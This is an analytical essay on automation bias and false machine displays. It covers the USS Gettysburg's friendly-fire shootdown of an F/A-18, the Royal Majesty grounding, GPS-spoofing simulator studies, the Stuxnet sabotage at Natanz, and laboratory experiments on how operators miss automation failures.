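The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that the Navy was fighting in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. The Gettysburg joined the Truman's group in the Red Sea on 18 December as its air-defence commander, in charge of protecting all the ships against aircraft and missiles. It had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025),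 a shortage of refuelling ships had also cut the group's joint training voyage from ten days to two.

On 21 December the Truman launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan them. Investigators found that the ship's watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

The Houthis responded earlier than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the carrier strike group shot down two of each and had reports of more drones in the air. Commanders diverted some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. According to Air Force Times, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the diversion surprised him and that he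 had called his superiors to voice concern.

While the aircraft were returning, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship's weapons. The ship's helicopter was also coming in to land. The Gettysburg fired its first missile at 11:25 p.m. GMT and its second about a minute later.

The pilot of the first F/A-18, which was working as a tanker, saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone he had been looking for, but it then turned towards him. The crew of the second F/A-18, which had refuelled from the first shortly before, saw the explosion, watched another missile turn towards them, and accelerated. They told investigators that the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and that their aircraft shook.

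### Four sources of identity, all degraded

The cruiser had several ways to recognise a friendly jet. IFF equipment could query it. The jet could also report its position and identity over the Link 16 data link, using a "precise participant location and identification" (PPLI) message. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary from before the investigation's release, explains that aircraft send these messages automatically. The ship's SPY-1 radar and the radar of an E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead, could show where the jet had come from.

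All four had problems that night or in the preceding weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detail about the faults, though their appearance on the screen has to be inferred in part from how the equipment works:

| Source | Reported problem | Probable appearance on a console |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Old replies remained on the display, encrypted replies did not appear, or replies did not match the shared tracks | A friendly jet with no friendly reply attached to it |
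| Link 16 | Repeated outages, and a fault affecting PPLI | No friendly symbol where the jet was |
| SPY-1 radar | Reduced coverage for the helicopter landing until shortly before the shots | Aircraft that were out of view for a time and then appeared without a history |
| E-2D radar | A malfunction | Missing or poorer tracks from the aircraft overhead |

The encrypted replies use Mode 5, the successor to the Mode 4 system that failed to identify the Tornado as friendly in 2003. The shared tracks come from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar measurements. Sailors also described "spiral tracks", apparently symbols that curled across the screen along paths no aircraft was flying.

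The timing of the Link 16 problem is less clear. According to the timeline in Air Force Times, the link was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., so that outage ended more than two hours before the shots. But investigators listed the PPLI fault among the ship's deficiencies at the time of the decision. A restored link can carry tracks while some friendly position reports are still missing, and a crew that had seen the link return might reasonably have assumed that it was fully working.

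The Gettysburg's faults mostly removed information from the display rather than putting wrong values on it. Missing IFF replies, missing position reports and tracks without a history do not contradict one another, so several separate faults could still leave the display internally consistent.

A different account of the missing identity circulated before the Navy published its findings. Navy Matters (2025), a blog, summarised an interview with Kevin Eyer, a retired Aegis cruiser captain, who said the ship's IFF had at first identified the aircraft as friendly, before the cruiser shut down its emissions to recover the helicopter. If he was right, the correct identification had appeared on the Gettysburg's own console and then disappeared. Eyer did not claim official knowledge, and the published findings that reporters have quoted do not confirm his version.

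### How "unknown" became "enemy missile"

The returning F/A-18s appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", which was incomplete but not false. In the Patriot van in 2003, the computer had displayed a missile. On the Gettysburg, according to the published findings, the watch team, not the computer, mistook the unknown contacts for enemy anti-ship missiles.

The crew seem to have concluded by elimination that the jet was a missile. They believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so a friendly aircraft should have appeared as friendly. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Cruise missiles had attacked the group earlier that night, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the attack had ended. The jet's direction was also consistent with a missile's, since a jet about to land on a carrier and a missile aimed at the carrier both fly towards it.

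Investigators attributed the error in part to "Expectation and false belief" that the two systems worked properly, and in part to distractions in the control room. Someone who believed the systems worked had some reason to infer a missile from the lack of an IFF reply. As an example with invented figures, suppose an unknown contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile before anyone checks for a reply. Working equipment gets a reply from 98 friendly jets in 100 and never from a missile. The lack of a reply is then 50 times as likely with a missile as with a jet, which raises the probability of a missile from 50% to 98%.

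If the equipment is dead, no jet replies either. The lack of a reply then says nothing about the contact, and the probability stays at 50%, although the screen looks exactly the same. A watch team does not have to know about the fault for this to matter. If they merely thought there was one chance in five that IFF was down, a friendly jet would fail to reply with probability

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216

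The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 4.6, and the probability of a missile falls to about 82%. That still leaves nearly one chance in five of killing two colleagues, which is a good reason to call the carrier first. The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed was even more harmful, because the state of the IFF equipment hardly matters if no friendly aircraft are in the air.

Multiple sailors told investigators that the Gettysburg had frequent IFF problems, and Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units. But the people who came on duty during the aircraft's return did not know that IFF had failed, as The Washington Times (2025) also reports. TWZ adds that crews had not properly reported such failures up the chain of command. A note at the change of watch that IFF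 was unreliable would have given the new team a reason to doubt the display.

The belief about the landings also had traceable causes. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but not every unit received it. Diverting strike aircraft to defence then changed which jets were in the air and when they would return. During the return, some radio messages went unacknowledged. The carrier and the cruiser were also giving aircrews conflicting information.

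AP summarises the report as faulting sailors who were poorly trained and relied too much on technology. The team trusted Aegis to show any friendly aircraft, which is a less visible form of automation bias. Nothing in the published findings indicates that Aegis recommended firing at the jets or classified them as missiles. The team supplied that identity themselves, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they labelled an airliner an F-14.

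### What the rest of the group knew

Investigators judged the decision to shoot wrong, given "the totality of information available" to the captain. They found that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly, according to The Washington Times. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a broader finding that watch teams across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

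Outside the Gettysburg's control room, the strike group's staff lawyer noticed at 11:25 "blue tracks", the colour of friendly forces, on what others had identified as an enemy cruise missile. So at least one display in the group correctly marked the contact as friendly. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

Neither the lawyer's observation nor the airmen's radio call clearly shows that the crew could have avoided the first shot. Air Force Times describes the lawyer's observation as the strike group's first sign that something was seriously wrong, and puts it in the same minute as the first launch. The radio call came from people who already knew that someone was shooting at them. Both are better evidence about the second shot, which the Gettysburg fired about a minute after the first. Investigators found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second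 shot. That was possible, but someone would have had to believe the lawyer or the airmen, work out which ship was firing and get an order through within that minute.

The nearly five minutes that followed are harder to excuse. The battle watch captain, who had authority to halt an engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire during that time, although word of possible friendly fire was spreading. The Navy had a code word for the situation, "Bittersweet". TWZ says that calls for a cease-fire went ignored or unheard, so some people may have tried to intervene. Both missiles had been fired by then, but the third aircraft was still at risk.

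Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile, which matters for judging how soon the ship recognised its mistake. AP writes that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times writes that the missile deactivated. The aircrew saw its motor burn out and the missile pass behind them and explode in the water. If the Gettysburg stopped it, somebody on board must have had doubts while it was still in flight, which is hard to reconcile with the long delay in ordering a cease-fire. The aircrew's testimony makes a miss more likely.

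The case that the first shot was avoidable depends mainly on what the investigators' "data points" were. The press reports do not list these, but some candidates are fairly clear. Hodges knew that commanders had kept strike aircraft in the air to defend the ships, because he had complained about it, and those aircraft had to return. The Truman's crew would have known which of its jets had not yet landed. A voice call to the carrier would not have relied on IFF or a working PPLI message, so it would have been an independent check.

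It is less certain whether there was time for that call. The Air Force Times timeline does not give the interval between the contacts' appearance and the first launch, but the radar regained full coverage only shortly before the engagements, which suggests that the interval was brief. The investigators' statement that there was enough time also refers to watch teams across the whole group, some of whom could have warned the cruiser before the contacts appeared on its screens.

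Much of the investigators' criticism concerned a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a superior or colleague seems to be making a mistake. The Georgetown study had counted the Navy's larger teams as a safeguard, but their size gave little protection on the Gettysburg because the sailors shared the same screens and the belief that everyone had landed.

### The captain's judgement and the fleet's software

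The investigation found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group, given the state of its equipment and training.

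The Navy's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), gives a narrower account. It names three contributing causes, all concerning people: too little joint training, forceful backup and group cohesion. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, though the same article lists the malfunctions that made the jets appear as unknown.

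Navy officers who briefed reporters were more open about problems with the equipment. One said that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and that other faults in the Aegis software had also put crews at risk in combat. The Gettysburg's captain could not have fixed a fleet-wide software defect.

A defender of the finding can reply that the software defect alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same defect and only one destroyed a friendly jet, something about the Gettysburg, such as its poor grasp of the return plan, must have made the difference. This argument has some force, but it is weakened by the lack of published figures on how often the other ships faced an unidentified friendly jet during a missile attack. If such encounters were rare, one shootdown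 is compatible with a high risk on every ship. A German warship also fired by mistake at a friendly aircraft in the Red Sea, an American MQ-9 drone, in February 2024. According to Business Insider, the missiles failed to reach the drone only because the warship's radar malfunctioned.

The investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and compensated for both the faulty equipment and his team's weak proficiency. That is a fair standard if he knew how unreliable the IFF was. The published findings show that the watch on duty did not know the IFF had failed, but not how much the captain knew. If nobody had told him, the stronger criticism is of the failure to report the fault to him, for which he was also partly responsible as captain.

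It is unclear whether the Navy punished him. Air Force Times says he was relieved of his post in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior official told reporters that measures against those involved ranged from withdrawing watch qualifications to procedures under military law. The Navy has not published the results.

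The remedies address both explanations. The Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis since the incident, and officials said work on the IFF fault extended across the fleet. The Navy also introduced 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units. Correcting the software should make friendly replies appear more reliably, and training can teach a crew what to do when they don't. Officials did not say whether a console now warns the watch when IFF stops working. Without such a warning, a crew could again mistake an IFF failure for an aircraft that is not replying.

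### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six airmen ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake. Press reports attributed the shots to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a detail absent from Central Command's statement.

The official statement establishes friendly fire, but the fighter pilot's role rests on press reports. Neither source explains why anyone took the F-15Es for enemies, and neither mentions a false automated label or a failed IFF system, so automation has no known role in the case. If a fighter pilot did fire, he had cockpit displays and perhaps a view of the aircraft, so his position differed from that of a supervisor in a control room.

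## Displays falsified on purpose: satellite navigation and the Natanz centrifuges

As far as anyone has shown, the false pictures on the NORAD, Patriot, Iranian and Gettysburg displays arose by accident. An attacker can choose an error that agrees with the rest of the display, as in the false meter readings that left no residual or medical scans altered before a radiologist sees them. But attackers usually control only part of what the operators could check. Falsifying a ship's satellite position doesn't change the depth of the water or the lights on shore. An accident at sea shows that a trained crew can overlook much of that evidence even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

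### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

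About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which starts from the last known position and estimates later ones from the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship west-southwest by about half a mile an hour on average. The main displays kept showing the ship on its planned track.

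The receiver signalled the failure with a one-second chirp and then showed the abbreviations "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite position) for the rest of the voyage, on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant but testified that they had not noticed them. The receiver also had an output for an external alarm, which nobody had connected.

The officers did check the ship's position during the 34-hour voyage:

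| Check | What it seemed to show | Why it did not expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting the position on a chart every hour | Ship on track | The coordinates came from the same GPS receiver |
| Looking at the map on the radar screen | Ship within 200 metres of its track | The map used the same position |
| Relying on the autopilot's position alarm | No discrepancy | It compared the receiver's estimate with the autopilot's own, and both used the same compass and speed log |
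| Finding the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes on radar | A target at the expected time, bearing and distance | It was probably another buoy, 15 miles away from the right one |
| Comparing GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | By the chief officer's account, positions about a mile apart | The NTSB concluded that the officers made no deliberate comparison |

The alarm is the clearest example of a consistency check that could not work. It was set to sound if the two positions differed by more than 200 metres, but after the cable came loose, both positions were versions of the same calculation. The alarm had usually sounded in earlier GPS failures, so the officers had some reason to take its silence as a sign that the GPS was working.

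The buoy should have been an outside check, because the radar had detected a real object. But the chief officer could not see the object in the glare of the setting sun, and he identified it by where it appeared relative to the supposed track. The identification therefore depended on the false position it seemed to confirm, much as the airline schedule on the Vincennes seemed to confirm that the airliner was not a scheduled flight.

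Loran-C was the best check. About twenty minutes before the cable came loose, the navigator compared it with GPS and found the two positions within about a mile of each other. If the drift was steady, they would have been five or six miles apart by midnight and about 14 miles apart at 17:00 the next day. The chief officer said he compared them at that time and found a difference of one mile. His account is hard to accept, because the Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier.

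In the last two hours, some evidence was visible without instruments. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He did not find the next buoy, but told the captain he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He also did nothing when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead shortly before the grounding.

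He could have found Nantucket by switching the radar from its 6-mile to its 12-mile range. The depth alarm, which the crew normally set to 3 metres of water under the keel, was still at the harbour setting of zero. The NTSB thought the correct setting might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

It is fairer to blame automation bias here than in the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the ship's officers had independent evidence within reach and hours in which to use it. The NTSB blamed their overreliance on automation, but also the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's failure to train its officers in how that system worked. The captain, for example, required hourly plots on the chart but did not realise that plotting GPS coordinates by hand could not verify them.

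### Student pilots with false GPS data

An attacker who falsified the ship's satellite position would have produced much the same main display, but without the letters "DR". *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested how 30 student pilots reacted to false navigation data in a simulated Cessna 172. Seven had no licence, 14 had a private licence or an instrument rating, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating.

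Each pilot flew three scenarios, and no alarm announced the false data:

| Flight | False data | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers, Florida, about 15 minutes | Distance, time and course, leading towards the wrong airport | The moving map, which still showed the true position |
| Approach to Tampa, about 10 minutes | Too high a speed, and a course towards the parallel runway | A separate airspeed indicator and the engine instruments |
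| Take-off from Daytona Beach, about 5 minutes | A speed that fell to zero | The view outside and the engine instruments |

The simulator left the outside view unchanged throughout, but the researchers added bad weather at Tampa so that the pilots could not check their speed and heading by looking outside.

The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, ranging from 42 seconds for the most experienced group to 52 for the beginners. The average is slightly longer than the Iranian operator had between detecting Flight PS752 and firing. Durieux and colleagues do not report how many pilots noticed the false data, so it is unclear how they counted any who never reacted.

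All the pilots appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure, and they made fewer serious errors overall. The experiment left out air traffic control, which might have seen a real aircraft leave its course. Some pilots flew in ways that would have been dangerous in a real aircraft. The researchers' categories of error included starting the wrong emergency procedure, slowing almost to a stall, and diving steeply to regain speed that the aircraft had never lost.

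The pilots spent about 71% of the measured viewing time on the primary flight display and related navigation figures. Pilots who spent more time on these tended to take longer to detect the anomaly, but the correlation was weak (0.189), accounting for less than 4% of the variation. The researchers also recorded signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first explanation. They treat this finding as exploratory because a single analyst coded the behaviour using an unvalidated measure.

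The false pictures in this study were not fully consistent. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, and other instruments kept showing correct values, so a pilot could often find the error by comparing displays. The falling airspeed is also an unrealistic effect of a GPS attack, because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure. The study is therefore better evidence about how pilots deal with conflicting instruments than about whether they can detect a false satellite position that agrees with all the other instruments.

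### Professional pilots and a false glide path

Professional pilots did better in *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), though under easier conditions. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator while the researchers falsified three systems in turn. One was the *glideslope*, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The false beam led to a point about two kilometres beyond the correct touchdown zone. An aircraft that followed it was about 350 feet too high all the way down but descended at a normal rate, and no alarm sounded.

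All 30 pilots seem to have noticed. Four saw the runway clearly enough to correct their path and land. The other 26 broke off the approach at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown.

The pilots could in principle have caught the error earlier by comparing their height with the approach chart, but many said that everything had seemed fine at first. The problem became clearer once they saw the lights beside the runway, which show by their colour whether an aircraft is too high and do not depend on the radio beam. In low cloud, the lights would have become visible later or not at all. Some pilots pointed out that a beam leading to a point short of the runway would be more dangerous, because the approach might look normal until very late.

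The volunteers knew that the study was about cyber-attacks, but not which systems the researchers would falsify or when. Smith and colleagues accept that this knowledge may have made the volunteers more alert than usual.

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) hid the purpose of their experiment by telling 22 pilots that it was about cockpit design. They analysed the flight paths of 21. On an approach to Munich, the pilots had to turn 3.8 miles before a radio beacon. In the attack group, the needle that points to the beacon swung round at 8 miles, as it normally does when an aircraft passes over it. On some flights, an air traffic controller had warned that the aircraft might be under cyber-attack and then barred further radio calls.

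| | Turned too early without a warning | Turned too early after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False needle movement | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Normal needle | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

A correct warning halved the number of errors, while a false warning caused three errors among pilots whose instruments were working. Neither difference was statistically significant in such small groups. The attack group failed more often overall, even though its members averaged about six times as many flying hours as the others. But the six failures out of ten can't be used to estimate how often pilots would fall for such an attack, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem that about half of them would fail.

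Neither Smith's team nor Durieux's had a comparison group that flew without false data, so neither could measure how often pilots suspect an instrument that is working correctly. The normal-needle group in Munich provided that comparison. *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026) added a control group to research on ship crews, with 61 certificated seafarers in a simulated passage of the Istanbul Strait.

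### Noticing a fault and diagnosing an attack

Gontar and colleagues use a model in which people detect deception in stages. A person first notices that something does not match what he expected, then thinks of possible explanations, tests them and decides whether the information is deceptive. If deception never occurs to him, he can notice the mismatch and still blame a broken instrument.

For a pilot about to land, that mistake may do no harm. He needs to know immediately which instrument to stop using, but he can learn the reason later. After breaking off their first approach, eight of Smith's pilots ignored the glideslope but kept using the radio beam that shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway centreline, because they had worked out which part was wrong. Eleven abandoned the whole landing system because they could not tell which part was wrong. The remaining seven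 landed by eye or used another radio beacon. None of the 26 needed to know they were under attack to make these choices.

The cause matters more if the attack continues. A pilot who assumes that one instrument has failed will reasonably turn to another, but an attacker may have falsified that one too. A random failure is much less likely to affect both.

Slow changes are harder to notice than sudden ones if people mainly watch for changes, but being gradual does little to hide an error from regular checks against an outside source. The Royal Majesty drifted about half a mile between hourly plots, and the navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda anyway. But the error accumulated, so an officer who compared the two systems directly would have seen the gap grow well beyond the normal difference within a few hours.

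People may notice a sudden error without diagnosing it correctly. Smith's pilots also received false warnings of a collision with another aircraft. They followed an average of 4.5 orders to climb or descend before limiting the system to less urgent alerts, and Smith and colleagues found that this attack took longest to identify. By the end, 26 of the 30 pilots had turned the system down or off. When a false alarm warned that they were about to hit the ground, 20 broke off their first approach, and 12 eventually switched the alarm off. The pilots who turned these systems down or off were right to distrust the warnings, but they also lost protection against a real collision.

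These results do not isolate the effect of how quickly a false value appears. The glideslope attack involved a different system and phase of flight from the false alarms, and every pilot faced the attacks in the same order. A test of this effect would introduce the same false value slowly to some pilots and suddenly to others, which none of the three flight studies did.

### Natanz

At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. Some time before 2010, a computer worm later named Stuxnet began interfering with them, and the staff had months to diagnose the problem. Most accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

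Iran has not published testimony from the control-room staff, so accounts of what they saw rely mainly on analysis of the worm's code. One version raised the pressure in the centrifuges while the screens repeated recorded readings from normal operation. A later version changed the rotors' speed while the screens continued to show normal speeds. The plant's protective software also received false readings, so it raised no alarm. The staff could not have found the fault by comparing the displays unless they noticed that the recorded readings were repeating exactly.

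Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who analysed the worm, pointed out that people in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. But they would have had to be there at the right time. According to analysts at the security company Symantec, one speed change lasted 15 minutes and the other 50, with about 27 days between them. A technician who measured the speed once at a random moment, with an instrument independent of the control system, would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of catching either change. An independent instrument that recorded continuously would have caught both.

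The breakage rate was visible for much longer. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that Iran had about 8,700 centrifuges installed and normally replaced up to 10% of them a year, which would mean fewer than 450 in six months. Around the end of 2009, workers removed 1,000 or more within a few months. International inspectors saw the removals through surveillance cameras outside the halls.

The staff must have noticed that many machines were failing, because they were replacing them. But the centrifuges were an old and unreliable design, so bad parts or poor assembly were plausible explanations. Inspecting the wreckage might not have revealed the cause, since a faulty rotor and a sound one driven too fast can both end up in pieces. Replacing the machines did not help, because the new ones ran under the same falsified controls. It is uncertain how many of the failures the worm caused. Their timing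 is consistent with sabotage, and Iran's president said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but nobody has published a count that separates sabotage from ordinary breakage.

In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found the worm while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. By November, outside analysts had worked out from the code that it was designed to interfere with centrifuge speeds.

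## What laboratory studies measured when automation failed without warning

Accidents cannot show how often supervisors miss a false picture, because nobody counts the false pictures that crews notice in time. In an experiment, researchers plant the failures, so they know how many there were. They can also compare people working with and without automation. The weakness of most of these experiments is that people had easy access to evidence that contradicted the automation, which a self-consistent false picture lacks.

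### Constant and varying reliability

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment on how well people detect failures in automation they are monitoring. Some participants had automation that failed at about the same rate throughout, while others had automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at detecting failures than those with varying reliability.

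When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore not hard to see, but people missed them when other work competed for their attention.

A likely explanation is that people decide how often to check the automation by how it has behaved recently. Operators have other tasks to attend to, and automation that always behaves the same way gives them no new reason to look at it. If its reliability varies, a bad spell draws their attention back, and some of that extra attention may last into the next good spell.

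Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, but a lower detection rate does not by itself prove that the participants checked too rarely. To show that, a study needs a standard for how much checking the task required.

### Silence and wrong advice

People make an *error of omission* when they miss an event because the automation did not report it. They make an *error of commission* when they follow the automation's wrong advice without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence.

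*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. The students used a simple flight simulator. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol aligned with a moving circle using a joystick. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

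Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly. It stayed silent at six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |

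The students without an aid noticed almost all of the six unannounced events, so the gauges and map were sufficient for anyone who watched them. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, which left little time for someone who was looking elsewhere. The omission rate may be too low, because the researchers counted any response, including pressing the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed the event.

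Errors of commission were more common. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, while nearly half followed at least five of the six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it announced events about 82% of the time and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Students who said they had left responsibility for the tasks to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

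The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. It raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered it by about 51 points, on average, on the 12 events where it failed. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five. People would probably become more careful with an aid that failed that often, so the real threshold may be higher. The calculation also weights every error equally, whereas in air defence one wrongly fired missile can outweigh many small gains in accuracy.

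### The false engine fire

Students with a few minutes' practice might trust an aid more readily than professionals would. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with electronic cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. In one part of the trials, the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew gave a false warning of an engine fire.

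While preparing for the flight, the pilots had received a reminder that five other indicators could show an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The result is more damaging than the shutdown rate alone because the pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it. When they had time to think, they themselves rejected the defence that shutting down the engine was a reasonable precaution, even though a fire warning demands a fast response.

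In these studies, pilots later "remembered" signs of fire that had never been present and used those memories to justify the shutdown. Mosier attributes this "phantom memory" to a tendency to see what one expects, and argues that experience can make it worse. She does not say how many pilots had such memories.

The pilots may have misread the panel at the time, or they may have filled in the missing signs later to make sense of what they had done. Their recollections cannot show which happened. If they misread the panel, a display that contradicted the warning looked consistent to them, and they had no reason to investigate further. If they filled in the signs later, they may have acted on the warning without looking at anything else.

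Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the condition automatically. The figures show that automation changed what crews did, but they can't be used to count the errors it caused, because the article does not explain whether shutting down the engine was a mistake.

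### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An aid displayed a diagnosis for 42 students, and the other 14 worked without the aid.

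Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could log every reading the student opened. The researchers had also worked out which readings each diagnosis required, usually two to four, which gave them a standard for how much checking was enough.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The students had practised only with correct diagnoses, but the instructions had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

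The other 24 aided students could tell a wrong diagnosis from a correct one and did not simply distrust the machine, since the aided groups had ordered the right repair for nearly all the earlier faults. The officers who rejected the false missile warnings never had to show that they could make the same distinction, because no real attack came.

Before the aid failed, the students opened fewer and fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, but they continued to open about 94% of the readings they needed. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that could have exposed it. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right.

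Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in. They tested this in a second experiment with 88 engineering students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Half the students had already been given one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
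|---|---|
| First experiment, no earlier failure | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Second experiment, no earlier failure | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Second experiment, one earlier failure | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although it was much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

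Four people are a small basis for a general claim, and they may have read the numbers correctly and forgotten them moments later. But the viewing times from the first experiment support the same interpretation, and Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight-management mode and still mistook the mode. The three students who "remembered" a normal nitrogen flow resemble the pilots who remembered signs of fire. The students had little experience with the system, so such memories can form without years of experience.

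The experiment suggests that a glance at his own readout might not have been enough to correct the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes.

Students who saw the aid make one wrong diagnosis early regained their trust over roughly the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check more thoroughly than students who had never seen it fail. This supports the explanation that variable reliability kept people alert in the 1993 study.

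A longer run of correct diagnoses did not have the effect the researchers expected. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after 20, a difference that was not statistically significant. The longest run lasted only about two hours, so we can infer little from it about a system that has worked for years.

The rate at which people accept a first wrong diagnosis varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, which found rates of 21% and 75%. Chance alone leaves wide margins in groups of this size. For the 9 of 44 in the second experiment, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 35%.

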